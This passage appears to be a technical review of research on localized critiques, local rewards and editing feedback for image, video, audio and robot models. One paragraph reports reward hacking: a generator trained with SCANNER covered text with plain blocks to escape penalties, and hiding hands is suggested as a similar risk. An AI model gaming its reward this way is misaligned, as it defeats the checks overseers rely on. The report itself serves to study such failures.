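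Training greatly improved Verus-Insight over its base model. It leads on DeeptraceReward partly because 2,000 of its 8,411 training examples came from that dataset. On Verus-Bench, both general-purpose models found more of the faults than Verus-Insight did.

A correct verdict is also weak evidence that a critic found the faults people noticed. VideoVeritas was right about 91% of the time on DeeptraceReward but found few of the marked faults. For the video with the plank, Verus-Insight planned to check a chicken's anatomy and the shape of a barn. It correctly called the video generated because of another fault it reported, but never mentioned the plank. In a video of a potter whose fingers merge with the clay, VideoVeritas did examine the hands, but described the result as natural for wet clay.

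Short faults are easy to miss. About 41% of the faults in Verus-Bench last a tenth of the video or less, which is at most half a second in a typical five-second clip. The models received about four frames per second, so such a fault appears in at most three frames.

### Preferences for each second

*DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) collects preferences without written critiques, but records when in the video each preference applies. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of outputs where people have chosen the better one. Annotators usually choose between whole videos, and they tend to favour slow ones because fast movement produces more visible faults. Training on these choices makes the generator's videos more static.

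Two videos from the same prompt may also show different things at the same moment, which makes them hard to compare second by second. Wu, Kag and colleagues therefore start from a real video, add noise to two copies and use the generator to remove it from each. Even when the mix of video and noise is three-quarters noise, the resulting copies keep the original movement but differ in their details, so both show the same action at the same moment. Annotators can then choose the better version of each segment, typically about one second long.

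In more than 60% of the pairs, each video was better in at least one segment. Suppose the first video is better in seconds 1, 2 and 4 and the second video in seconds 3 and 5. A single preference for the first video would also teach the generator to imitate its faults in seconds 3 and 5. DenseDPO compares the videos separately in each segment and adds up the results, so the second video serves as the better example in seconds 3 and 5.

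With a third of the labelled data, DenseDPO produced much better movement than ordinary DPO and matched it on visual quality, consistency and fit with the prompt. The matched pairs alone don't explain this, because using them with one preference per pair gave worse visual quality and fit with the prompt than ordinary DPO. Labelling each segment raised both to ordinary DPO's level, although part of the benefit may come from having several judgments per pair, regardless of which segments they refer to.

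General-purpose VLMs also benefited from shorter segments, judging them well but five-second videos poorly. Training on GPT's segment labels worked almost as well as training on human labels. However, a preference label for one segment doesn't identify whether the problem was a hand, a face or the lighting.

### Critiques of whole songs

In audio, even an exact time may not be enough to identify a fault. A voice, a guitar and a hiss can occur in the same second, so a critic who writes "the distortion at 1:20" may also need to say which sound is distorted. Other complaints, such as that a song is forgettable, are not about any one moment.

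*MuseCritic* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to critique a complete song and then score it. The critique covers coherence, memorability, the singer's breathing and phrasing, the clarity of the structure, and overall musicality. The instructions call for audible evidence, such as where the singer breathes or how the energy changes between sections, but not for times. A listener who reads that the breathing is uneven therefore has to search the song for the place where it happens.

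The 2,199 training songs had expert scores but no written critiques. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the critiques after receiving each song and its scores, and two music experts checked each one against the recording. The model first learned to write similar critiques. It then wrote its own for the same songs and learned to predict the expert scores from the song and critique together.

When scoring 200 test songs from 1 to 5, the model with critiques had an average squared error of 0.23. A version without critiques had an error of 0.50 but ranked the songs almost as well, so the critiques mainly helped the model use the scale as the experts did. The comparison may overstate the value of critiques, because an older type of model that scores the audio directly had an error of only 0.29 after training on the same songs.

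The scores depend on the content of the critiques. When the researchers gave the scoring step a critique of a different song, the error rose to 0.43 on average. (ImageDoctor's heatmaps, by contrast, hardly changed when a placeholder replaced its reasoning.) Music experts also reviewed 100 of the model's critiques for accuracy and audible evidence. At least two of the three reviewers accepted 96 of them. These tests support the critiques as descriptions of whole songs, but don't measure whether anyone could use the critiques to find a fault.

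Zhuang and colleagues then used the average of the five scores as the reward for training a small song generator. It did slightly better, by 0.01 to 0.08 points on nine measures, than a generator whose reward model used no critiques. The generator received only the average score, which did not identify the part of a song that was at fault.

In the evaluation, some generated songs failed to end and turned into a long stretch of noise with a clear start, so the main results cover only the first four minutes of each song. The generator trained with critiques scored 7.45 for enjoyment on those four minutes and 7.03 on the complete recordings. The lower score doesn't show where the problem is, but an editor could use a critique such as "noise from 4:10 onwards" to decide where to cut.

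### Which sounds occur, and in what order

*T2A-Feedback* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) checks individual sounds in generated audio, but it produces scores and no written critiques. If the prompt asks for a dog barking, then a door slamming, then a car starting, a language model splits it into these three events, and a sound-separation model extracts a track for each. The system then measures how well each track matches its description and uses the lowest of the three values as the score for the whole recording, so one missing sound is enough to give a low score.

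To check the order, the system finds when each track first rises above a set volume and compares every pair of events:

order score = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

If the door slams before the dog barks and the car comes last, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so the score is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

The researchers tested the first score by adding an unrelated event to a correct description and checking whether the system chose the original. It did in 90% to nearly 100% of cases on three datasets, compared with 69% to 86% for CLAP, a model that compares the whole recording with the whole description. The system was less accurate when the events were reversed instead. It chose the correct description in 78% to 80% of cases with two events, but in only 54% to 58% with three, where guessing would give 50%. The volume rule may partly explain these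 errors, since a sound that fades in slowly crosses the threshold late.

The system outputs a set of numbers, but it has a matching value and a start time for each event. A simple program could turn these into a timed remark such as "the door slams at 2 seconds, before the dog barks". Such remarks would cover only events that the prompt names, so they would miss faults such as a click or a distorted voice.

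*QualiSpeech* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) deals with such faults in speech. Its dataset covers 11 aspects of speech quality and includes detailed written comments. Audio language models trained on it could describe noise and distortion, including their type and how they behave over time. These descriptions are closer to a timed critique than MuseCritic's comments on whole songs or T2A-Feedback's scores.

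### When the critique and the clip don't match

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Singing Timbre Popularity Assessment Based on Multimodal Large Foundation Model*, show what can go wrong when a critique doesn't say when each fault occurs. A vocal coach listened to 1,000 full karaoke performances and wrote short critiques of each singer's breath control, tone, emotional expression and technique. The songs lasted three to five minutes, but the audio language model could process only about 30 seconds on the researchers' hardware, so they trained it on random 30-second clips, each paired with the coach's critique of the full performance.

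Suppose a song lasts four minutes and the singer runs out of breath once, from 3:20 to 3:25. A random 30-second clip can start at any point in the first 210 seconds, but it includes part of the fault only if it starts between 2:50 and 3:25. That is 35 seconds out of 210, or one clip in six. In the other five, the singer breathes well, but training still teaches the model to write that the singer runs out of breath. The model may learn that coaches often complain about breath, and then make the same complaint about singers who breathe well.

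The same mismatch affects scores, since a weak chorus can lower the score attached to a good verse. For scoring, the researchers removed the language model and used lighter audio networks that could process the whole song. They had listeners compare three songs at a time, from the top, middle and bottom of a system's ranking. Listeners agreed with the full-song system's order 77% to 83% of the time, depending on the quality judged, and with the order from systems trained on clips 47% to 58% of the time. The full-song networks also differed in design and training, so the length of the audio may not explain the whole gap. Models trained on one set of random clips did poorly on other clips from the same test songs, which is more direct evidence against training on clips.

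The researchers kept the clips for written feedback. In use, the system divides a song into 30-second pieces, writes a critique of each and joins them, and a larger language model turns the result into advice. The system therefore covers the whole song, and each critique comes from a known half minute. But the model that writes the critiques still learned from mismatched pairs, and Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the problem isn't fully resolved. If the model has learned to criticize the breathing regardless of the clip, it could repeat that criticism for all eight pieces of a four-minute song.

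The experiments test the scores, not the written critiques, so it isn't known how often a critique describes something that is actually in its clip. The feedback system already runs in more than 800 karaoke venues and has over 200,000 users a month.

If the coach had noted a time beside each remark, the researchers could have paired the remark about breath only with clips that included 3:20 to 3:25. General remarks, such as "lacks emotional depth", could have stayed with the full performance. With timed remarks, the researchers could also have checked the model's critiques clip by clip.

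## Whether stating the place improves training and repair

Developers can train a generator without knowing where its faults are. A score for the whole image is easy to get because a model can produce it without drawing any boxes, and training on many samples tends to reveal which parts led to the score. Collecting the locations of faults takes more work. People spent about 12,500 hours preparing the data for the critic in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, which marks faults only in written text.

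Flow-GRPO, the method behind Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's large gain on GenEval, uses only whole-image scores. A flow-matching model normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise to the finished image, so its steps have no probabilities for training to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO adds a little random noise at each step, which gives each step a probability. Training then tries to increase

advantage × (new probability of the step ÷ old probability of the step)

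The model becomes more likely to repeat the steps that produced an above-average image and less likely to repeat those that produced a below-average one. A limit on the ratio and a penalty for differing from the original model keep the changes small.

A better critic improves this kind of training even if the reward doesn't show where the faults are. Guo and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and scored the images with ImageReward, a model that predicts how much people will like an image. The average score rose from 0.818 to 1.002 when the reward came from PickScore, an older preference model, and to 1.029 when it came from ImageDoctor's whole-image scores. RAHF's improvement to Muse also came from whole-image scores alone.

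To find out what location adds, researchers would have to train on the same judgments with and without their locations. The published comparisons come close to this, but most also change something else.

### Designers' comments with and without marks

In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), 21 designers at Apple gave feedback on web pages that a language model had written. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each of four methods, in random order. The methods were choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, drawing boxes or points with a comment on each, and editing the page directly.

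The researchers then had a language model revise each page's code to address the comments, and labelled the revised page as better than the original. When a comment came with a box, software found the page element that overlapped the box most and quoted that element's code to the language model along with the comment.

Six members of the research team compared the original and revised pages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they preferred the revised page, and how the page-writing model changed after training on each kind of feedback.

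| | Comments alone | Comments with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with feedback | 152 | 181 |
| Comments per page | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Average length of the text | 87.1 characters | 42.2 characters |
| Experts preferred the revised page | 57.3% | 63.6% |
| Effect on the trained model | None, or slightly worse | Best of the six models compared |

With marks, the designers didn't have to describe which element they meant, and they wrote about 490 comments in the time they took to write about 290 without marks.

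For the last row of the table, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used each one to train Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the model that had written the pages. The same six people then judged the results. The reward model trained on marked comments also improved two other code models, and the judges preferred pages from one of them, Qwen3-Coder, to GPT-5's.

Choosing between pairs of pages was the quickest way to give feedback, and the designers made 1,063 choices. But the researchers agreed with only 49.2% of them, and the model trained on them did worst. The researchers agreed most often with direct edits (76.1%), but each edit took almost three and a half minutes, and the designers finished only 64. The small number may be why the model trained on edits did worse than the one trained on marked comments.

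These results support marking as a way to collect feedback, but they don't show that the location itself made the difference. With marks, designers tended to write about details, such as "make this text larger". Without marks, they wrote more about the whole page, such as its poor information hierarchy. A language model can probably enlarge text more reliably than it can improve a hierarchy, with or without a box. Wu and colleagues expect stronger models to make better use of general comments, which could narrow the gap. They don't report a direct test, which would delete the boxes from the marked comments and have the language model revise the same pages.

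The difference in agreement is also small. The researchers made 695 ratings across the four kinds of feedback. If these were split evenly, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 6.3 points almost a quarter of the time. The comparison of trained models uses 405 judgments, or about 27 per pair. The judges didn't know which model had produced a page, but they had all worked on the project, and outside designers might have different tastes.

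Location had no role in the later stages of training either. The reward models gave each screenshot a single score, and the page-writing model learned only from those scores. The boxes could help only by leading to better revisions or by prompting designers to write more useful comments.

### Turning marked faults into local rewards

DenseFlow-GRPO and BoxFlow-GRPO, two extensions of Flow-GRPO, both use location in the training update, but they treat a malformed hand in an otherwise good image differently.

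Guo and colleagues created DenseFlow-GRPO to use ImageDoctor's heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues, who examined its public code, report that each image still has a single advantage, and that the heatmap only reduces its effect:

update at a position = advantage × ratio × (1 − heatmap value)

Suppose an image has an advantage of +1.4, and the heatmap has a value of 0.8 on a six-fingered hand. The update then reinforces the hand with a strength of 0.28 and the rest of the image with a strength of 1.4, which is sensible. But if the advantage is −1.4, the same weighting pushes the model away from the good face and table five times as hard as from the flawed hand.

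The paper by Guo and colleagues describes a different method, which adds a separate reward for each pixel and then calculates an advantage for each position. It isn't clear which version produced their results.

Zhang and colleagues designed BoxFlow-GRPO to give each position its own reward. The SDG detector marks the faults in each image, and the method subtracts a penalty wherever a box covers the image:

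local reward = image reward − s × (0.5 × artifact importance + 0.05 × mismatch importance) ÷ 100

Here s is the standard deviation of the image rewards in the group. If several boxes of the same type overlap, only the highest importance counts.

Suppose an image has a reward of 0.70, the group's standard deviation is 0.10, and the detector gives a malformed hand an importance of 80. The penalty is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.04, so the reward is 0.66 inside the box and 0.70 outside it.

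BoxFlow-GRPO then compares eight images from the same prompt, one position at a time. If their average reward is 0.70 and none of the other seven has a fault at that position, the advantage is 0 outside the box and about −0.35 inside it. The update pushes the model away from what it generated inside the box and has no effect elsewhere.

The penalties are small compared with the differences between images. If the same malformed hand appeared in an image with a reward of 0.84, its advantage would be about 1.1, compared with 1.4 for the rest of the image, so training would still reinforce the hand, but less strongly.

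Comparing images by position has other weaknesses. A hand in one image may be in the same position as a lamp in another. Also, if all eight images have an equally bad hand in the same place, the penalties cancel out.

The coefficient for mismatches is a tenth of the one for artifacts because mismatch boxes are usually much larger. This balances the total penalties, but it can make a serious mismatch count for less at each point than a less important artifact. For the ballerina who should have been upside down, the penalty per point would be about 0.05 standard deviations for the wrong pose (importance 95) and 0.11 for a malformed hand (importance 22).

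### Results of training with local rewards

Guo and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO and DenseFlow-GRPO using the same critic, ImageDoctor. Flow-GRPO used only its scores, and DenseFlow-GRPO also used its heatmaps.

| Average on the test prompts | Original model | Scores only | Scores and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.818 | 1.029 | 1.100 |
| CLIPScore (match with the prompt) | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.969 |
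| UnifiedReward (overall quality) | 2.903 | 2.960 | 3.000 |

The whole-image scores produced about three quarters of the total gain in ImageReward, and the heatmaps added the rest. The heatmaps mattered more for CLIPScore, where they produced 0.013 of the 0.018 gain. Guo and colleagues claim a 10% improvement over whole-image rewards, which matches the gap in ImageReward between their full method and training with PickScore. The gap is 7% when the whole-image rewards come from the same critic that the full method uses.

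This comparison is fairly close to a test of whether location helps, but the heatmaps also contain judgments that the scores may not reflect. A generator might have benefited just as much if the critic had counted the marked faults and lowered the score for the whole image.

The benefit also didn't carry over well to other generators. When Zhang and colleagues tested DenseFlow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev, it raised CLIPScore by 3.6% but lowered the average across five measures by 1.0%. On Qwen-Image, the average fell by 5.1%.

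BoxFlow-GRPO did better in the same tests. On FLUX.1-dev, it improved all five measures, by 2.4% on average. The next table gives the Qwen-Image results as changes from the original model. Flow-GRPO and BoxFlow-GRPO both took their image reward from a general preference model, UnifiedReward-2.0.

| Measure | Flow-GRPO | DenseFlow-GRPO | BoxFlow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | +2.6% | +0.5% | +0.6% |
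| CLIPScore | −4.7% | −2.9% | −0.4% |
| HPSv3 (predicted preference) | +16.1% | +1.6% | +1.4% |
| DeQA (image quality) | +3.0% | −9.4% | +1.1% |
| Probability that the image is real | −23.0% | −15.2% | +3.0% |
| Average | −1.2% | −5.1% | +1.1% |

BoxFlow-GRPO's lead over Flow-GRPO depends on the fifth measure, which comes from a model trained to detect generated images. Without it, Flow-GRPO's average gain would be 4.3% and BoxFlow-GRPO's 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the fifth measure matters because Flow-GRPO's images drifted towards illustration and anime, which raised the scores from preference models but made photographs look less realistic. That is a good reason to include the measure, but less realism is not the same as more malformed hands, which none of the five measures counts directly.

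BoxFlow-GRPO also changed the generator less than Flow-GRPO did. Its measures moved by at most 3.0% on Qwen-Image. The penalties, wherever they were placed, may have prevented the drift towards illustration by reducing the influence of the preference model's reward.

Zhang and colleagues don't report a control that applies the same penalties to the whole image. In the example with the malformed hand, this control would lower the reward equally everywhere, either by the full 0.04 or by a smaller amount that kept the total penalty the same. BoxFlow-GRPO worked better on average than Flow-GRPO, but it differed both in using a second critic, the SDG detector, and in where it applied the penalties. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from location.

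The choice of coefficients adds some further doubt, because Zhang and colleagues compared three values of the mismatch coefficient on FLUX.1-dev using the same prompts as the main results. The average gains were 0.7%, 2.4% and 1.3%, and only the value they adopted improved all five measures. People didn't rate images from any of these trained generators, so we don't know whether they would notice the difference.

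### Scoring each piece of written text

Local rewards are easier to apply to written text because the prompt specifies the wording of each sign or title. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* takes advantage of this with a critic called TextDART and a training method called SCANNER.

TextDART is a VLM that finds each piece of text in an image and transcribes exactly what is there, with special markers for malformed letters. It doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't read a garbled word as the word it expects. Software then matches the transcriptions to the requested texts and scores each one:

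text reward = 0.5 × correct wording + 0.5 × well-formed letters

Text that the prompt requested but the image lacks gets a reward of 0. The software assigns this reward to the area where the text appears in other images from the same prompt. If no image contains the text, the method can't assign the reward to a location.

SCANNER compares the same text across images, wherever it appears. If a poster's title is at the top of one image and at the bottom of another, SCANNER compares the two titles. This avoids BoxFlow-GRPO's problem when a hand in one image is in the same position as a lamp in another. In an ablation, comparing rewards position by position made training unstable, while comparing the same text worked best.

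The method then applies each text's advantage to the part of the image that contains that text. It scales the advantages so that a long paragraph doesn't outweigh a small label just because it covers more of the image. In the early steps, when the text's position is still uncertain, SCANNER relies more on a whole-image advantage, and it shifts towards the local advantages as the noise decreases.

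The experiments include the nearest thing to a control for location, a comparison of three ways of training the same generator, Qwen-Image-2512. One version averaged the rewards for all the texts in an image into a single score and trained with Flow-GRPO. Another used only local advantages, and the full method combined local and whole-image advantages.

| Test | Rewards averaged over the image | Local only | Local and whole-image |
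|---|---|---|---|
| English word accuracy (CVTG-2K) | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.878 |
| English long texts (LongText-Bench) | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| English spelling errors (OneIG-Bench, lower is better) | 19.41 | 17.26 | 13.44 |
| Chinese long texts (LongText-Bench) | 0.972 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| Chinese spelling errors (OneIG-Bench, lower is better) | 11.43 | 9.43 | 8.56 |

Local advantages alone did better than the averaged score on all ten Chinese measures and on eight of the twelve English ones. Three measures in each language come from a benchmark that TextDART itself scores, which could favour a generator trained on its rewards. Without these, local advantages still did better on all seven remaining Chinese measures but on only five of the nine English ones. Adding the whole-image advantage helped a good deal, so local rewards seem to work best as a supplement to a whole-image score.

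This is stronger evidence that location helps than the BoxFlow-GRPO results, because the averaged and local versions used the same critic and the same scores for each text. The comparison still isn't perfectly controlled, because SCANNER also changes how the update limits the probability ratio and keeps the background closer to the original model than it keeps the text.

SCANNER also helped with other critics. With a reward based on ordinary text recognition, word accuracy on FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.686 under Flow-GRPO to 0.809 under SCANNER. With TextPecker, another critic that detects malformed letters, it rose from 0.772 to 0.807. These comparisons are less controlled, because the researchers also had to change the critics from reading the whole image to reading one region at a time.

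Ten participants also chose which of four unlabelled images had the most accurate text. They picked the image from TextDART and SCANNER 46.8% of the time, the one from TextPecker and Flow-GRPO 22.5% of the time, and the one from the original generator 21.3% of the time. The study changed both the critic and the training method, so it doesn't show how much location contributed to their preference.

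Local rewards also gave generators a new way to avoid penalties without fixing errors. In one version of SCANNER, the generator covered text with plain blocks, which removed the malformed letters that the critic would have penalized. The researchers prevented this by penalizing changes to the background twice as heavily as changes to the text. A generator penalized for badly drawn hands could similarly learn to hide them in pockets, although nobody has tested this for the methods above.

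The results for text may not apply to hands and faces. A prompt lists the texts but not the six hands of three people at a table, and matching one person's left hand across eight images would be much harder than matching a text.

### Giving marked regions more weight in preference training

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler use of location in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, BiDPO, trains a generator on pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as a ball that is red in one image and yellow in the other. Each image has its own caption, and the generator learns to match the image with that caption and not with the other one.

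The researchers know what changed because they made the second image by editing the first. An object detector draws boxes around the objects. During training, errors inside the boxes of the changed objects have a weight of 1, and errors elsewhere a weight of 0.5. The method doesn't use boxes for pairs that differ in the number of objects or their positions, since judging these requires the whole image.

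Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL with and without the extra weight on these regions. The table gives the overall score on three tests of whether images match complex prompts.

| Test | Original model | Without regions | With regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench | 43.57 | 53.10 | 54.37 |
| GenEval | 53.29 | 60.71 | 62.14 |
| DPG-Bench | 73.38 | 77.53 | 78.84 |

This test isolates the effect of location better than the others because only the weighting changed. The regions improved results on all three benchmarks, but by only 1.3 to 1.4 points. Training without them had already produced between 76% and 88% of the total improvement. The added gain was small partly because the pairs themselves provide information about location. When two images differ only in the colour of a ball, comparing them already directs most of the training towards the ball, so a box adds little.

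The detailed results give mixed evidence that the boxes caused the gains. On T2I-CompBench, the scores for colour, shape and texture rose by 2.3 to 3.0 points, while the scores for spatial relations and counting barely changed. This is consistent with the boxes causing the gains, since the method used them only for colour, shape, texture and actions. On GenEval, however, the scores for colour didn't change, and counting improved from 0.52 to 0.56 although the counting examples had no boxes.

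In this experiment, software produced the boxes using information about which objects the edit had changed, and no critic wrote or marked anything. The boxes were therefore probably more reliable than those from a critic that has to find an unknown fault. The benefit could be smaller with less accurate boxes.

### Repairing a marked fault

Stating where an error is should matter more for repair than for training. Training can average over thousands of samples to find which part of an image was wrong, but an editor repairing a single image can't. In ReflectionFlow, the generator has to infer the location from a written critique, while RAHF and the SDG detector supply it.

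Muse uses RAHF's heatmap as a mask and repaints only the faulty region, following the original prompt. It produces several versions, and the one with the best RAHF plausibility score is kept. The published examples look better after repainting, but Liang and colleagues didn't measure how often the method succeeds. The mask doesn't describe the fault, so if a hand has six fingers, Muse repaints it without the information that there was one too many.

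Zhang and colleagues gave an image editor, GPT-Image-1.5, each image with the SDG detector's boxes marking the faults, along with the detector's descriptions of them. In two comparison conditions, the same editor received either ImageDoctor's heatmaps and written feedback or only the original prompt. Two people compared the results for 873 images without knowing which method had produced each result.

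| SDG's edit compared with | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageDoctor's feedback | 11.0% | 85.1% | 3.9% |
| The prompt alone | 10.3% | 86.9% | 2.8% |

When the judges saw a difference, they preferred SDG's edit about three quarters of the time. But they usually saw no difference, even when the other edit was made without a critique. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a strong editor and to images that were often already good. An editor can find some mismatches from the prompt alone. If the prompt is "a single lion cub", for example, it can remove a second cub without a critique.

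When the researchers reran the SDG detector on the edited images, it found 38% fewer faults after edits that used its own feedback, 31% fewer after edits that used the prompt alone, and 26% fewer after edits that used ImageDoctor's feedback. SDG had an advantage in this test because the same detector reported the faults and checked the repairs, so the other two figures are more informative. ImageDoctor's feedback led to fewer repairs than the prompt alone, perhaps because its heatmaps directed the editor to hands and faces that were already correct.

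These results show that SDG's critiques can help an editor, but not how much of the help comes from the boxes rather than the words. If a critique says that an image shows a modern Ford Fiesta when the prompt asked for a Mark 2, the reader doesn't need a box to find the car. Zhang and colleagues could have measured the boxes' effect by also giving the editor the same descriptions without them.

In the RePlan experiments, adding annotated regions to the instructions in MagicBrush made the edits more accurate. This comes closer to testing whether stating the place improves repair, but those instructions already stated what to change, whereas a critique such as "the hand is wrong" leaves the editor to work out both the place and the repair.

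## Critiques whose words fit more than one place

When "the hand is wrong" could refer to several hands, the fault is a clue to which one the critic means, but only if the system can distinguish a malformed hand from a normal one.

Most measurements of how systems handle unclear wording come from image editing, where the text is an instruction such as "make the straw green". Results on finding the target also apply to critiques, because the system has to find the right straw whether someone wants to change it or complains about it. But an instruction lacks the clue that a fault provides, since nothing about a yellow straw shows that somebody wants it green. A critique may also leave the system to work out the repair. Editing tests are therefore a rough guide to how often a system would act on the wrong part of an image after a critique.

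### Several similar objects

*Is This Edit Correct?* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 image editors on 1,000 instructions. About a fifth of these required the editor to pick out one object from several similar ones. In one, the editor must give the lemonade cup a green straw, and the edit fails if the straw in the orange juice changes. In another, the editor must put extra packages in the hands of the person wearing blue, and the edit fails if a courier in yellow gets them. A VLM judged whether each edit met the requirement, and the researchers repeated the test with a second VLM as judge. The table gives the pass rates of six editors on these instructions.

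| Editor | Judged by Qwen3-VL-30B | Judged by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 | 53.4% | 70.0% |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 50.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Nano Banana | 48.0% | 67.2% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 35.3% | 38.7% |
| Janus-4o | 7.3% | 20.1% |

Even the best editor failed on 30% to 47% of the instructions, depending on the judge. The judges' pass rates for Nano Banana differ by 19 points, so the true failure rates are uncertain. Ambiguous wording doesn't explain the failures, because Ding and colleagues had removed instructions with ambiguous targets. The editors often got the target wrong even when there was only one right target, and they would probably do no better when the words fit two objects equally well.

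Newer editors do better. Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InterCoG*, wrote 500 instructions for crowded photographs and drew a box around each target. They then measured the share of the changed area that fell inside the box. It averaged 0.66 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.81 for its successor, GPT-Image-1.5. For Nano Banana it averaged 0.61, and for Nano Banana Pro 0.87. However, an average of 0.81 could mean either that the editor changed the wrong object about a fifth of the time or that every edit extended slightly outside its box.

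InterCoG, the researchers' own editor, scored 0.89 but still had trouble with objects in a row. It tended to skip an object that was mostly hidden and start counting from the first one in full view. Suppose a critic writes that "the second cup from the left" has no handle, and a sliver of another cup shows at the left edge of the picture. Some people would count the sliver and others wouldn't, so the phrase could refer to either of two cups unless the critic also clicks on the one they mean.

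### Pronouns and unfinished phrases

Words such as "it" depend on something outside the sentence. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for scoring edited images in which a language model first names the object that should change, using the instruction but not the picture. The researchers checked 100 instructions and found that the model named the objects correctly in more than 97% of them. The failures they list are "Could it be eggs?" and "It could be just french fries," where the model couldn't identify what "it" was without the picture.

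The failure rate is low because most people who write a single instruction name the object. Someone giving one comment after another is more likely to write "now it's too big", so pronouns may cause a higher failure rate for critiques. Giving the model the picture and the earlier comments would often solve the problem.

Corrections to robots also leave things out. "A bit more" makes sense only to a listener who remembers the last movement, and LILAC, the joystick system, handles each remark separately. Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, describe DROC, a system that deals with such remarks by sorting them. A language model decides what each remark depends on:

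- "Move right a little bit" doesn't depend on anything earlier.
- "Keep going" depends on the last interaction.
- "Now you can continue" depends on the initial interaction, before the person began correcting the robot.

DROC then retrieves only the relevant part of the history and gives it to the language model that writes the robot's next program. Zha and colleagues did this because a full history is long and can obscure the information that matters.

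### Left, right and forward

The critique "left hand has six fingers" can refer to either hand. If the person in the picture faces the viewer, their left hand is on the right side of the image. If the critic means the person's own left hand, an editor that takes "left" to mean the left side of the image will repaint the wrong hand. Words like "left" depend on a frame of reference, the viewpoint from which the listener should understand them.

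Directions to a robot can use more frames of reference. "Move forward a bit" could mean forward for the robot, the person watching or the object. When the robot is opening a drawer, Zha and colleagues interpret the phrase as "move towards the drawer", whichever way the robot faces. They noticed that people usually give directions relative to the object, so their system, DROC, has a language model choose between the object's frame and an absolute one. DROC also gives the model information about the object's geometry, such as the direction its surface faces, to help it work out the object's frame.

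Neither of DROC's options is designed for the speaker's own viewpoint. Someone standing opposite the robot, for example, may say "left" and mean their own left.

"A bit" is also vague. DROC scales such distances to the size of the object, so the robot would move less for a matchbox than for a drawer. This is a sensible default, but a person watching the gripper miss a handle by a centimetre may be thinking of the size of the error rather than the size of the drawer.

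### Fuzzy edges and remarks about the whole

Some words identify a part without showing where it ends. "The shoulder looks wrong" leaves unclear how much of the arm to repaint, and smoke has no clear edge. When a user asked InterCoG to edit such a region, it sometimes drew unclear boundaries, especially where the target joined something else. For repairs, an imprecise boundary may matter less than choosing the wrong object, since RePlan's edits stayed nearly as good when its boxes were shifted.

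A remark may also leave unclear whether it concerns one part or the whole output. "Too dark" under a portrait could refer to the face or the entire photograph. If only the face is too dark, brightening the whole photograph may wash out a sky that was fine.

Vaguer remarks don't name a fault at all. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing*, Mao, Cai and colleagues (2025) gave their editor, VAREdit, a few deliberately unclear instructions. "Look better" and "add some style" changed nothing, while "make the sky louder" removed a cloud. They see a degree of robustness in this behaviour, which seems generous. When nothing changes, the user can't tell whether the image needed no improvement or the editor failed to interpret the request. The missing cloud is worse, because the editor acted on one possible meaning and the user found out only afterwards. These few examples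 don't show how common either response is, but a critique such as "it looks dull" could easily lead to either one.

### How widely a robot should apply a correction

Robots that remember corrections face another kind of ambiguity. Suppose a robot arm passes close to a full cup and someone says, "Not so close." The robot can see the cup, and the direction is clear, but the robot can't tell from the remark how long the rule lasts or what else it covers.

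| What the robot takes the remark to cover | What it does the next day |
|---|---|
| This movement | Passes close to the same cup again |
| This cup | Avoids the cup, but passes close to a full glass |
| All cups | Avoids empty cups too, and takes longer to clear the table |
| Every object in every task | Keeps its distance from a plate it is supposed to wipe |

If the robot applies the correction too narrowly, the user has to repeat it, which is annoying but easy to notice. Applying it too widely changes the robot's behaviour in tasks that nobody complained about, and the user may not connect the change with something they said last week.

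DROC tries to store each correction according to how widely it applies. After a task or a movement, a language model reads the conversation and extracts what could be useful later. DROC can retrieve some of this for any task, such as "the robot can only grasp one thing at a time" or the user's preference for milk over coke. Other information, such as how far to pull a drawer, applies to one kind of task or object. Before DROC reuses it, the language model picks out stored tasks with a similar meaning, and DROC then chooses the one whose object looks most like the new one. When the robot has to open a different drawer, for example, DROC compares the handles.

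In the first round of tasks, DROC needed half as many corrections as a method in which a language model writes robot code directly. After two rounds, it needed few or none. But a correction for one object may not suit another that looks similar. If two drawers have the same handle but one is much shallower, the pulling distance stored for the deeper drawer could make the robot keep pulling after the shallower one has stopped.

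Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, take a simpler approach. In their system, ARCHITECT, a language model writes the robot's program and revises it after each correction. The system turns each correction into a written "skill" and loads every stored skill before every later task, so the model has to determine which ones apply.

A correction can be stored as a rule that covers more than the user mentioned. In one example, a user told the robot to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to let go while the box was still high enough to fall. ARCHITECT stored this as a rule for placing any object on any surface whose exact height is uncertain. Under this rule, the robot moves down by up to 25 cm, stops when it detects a force of about 5 newtons (roughly the weight of half a kilogram), and then opens its gripper.

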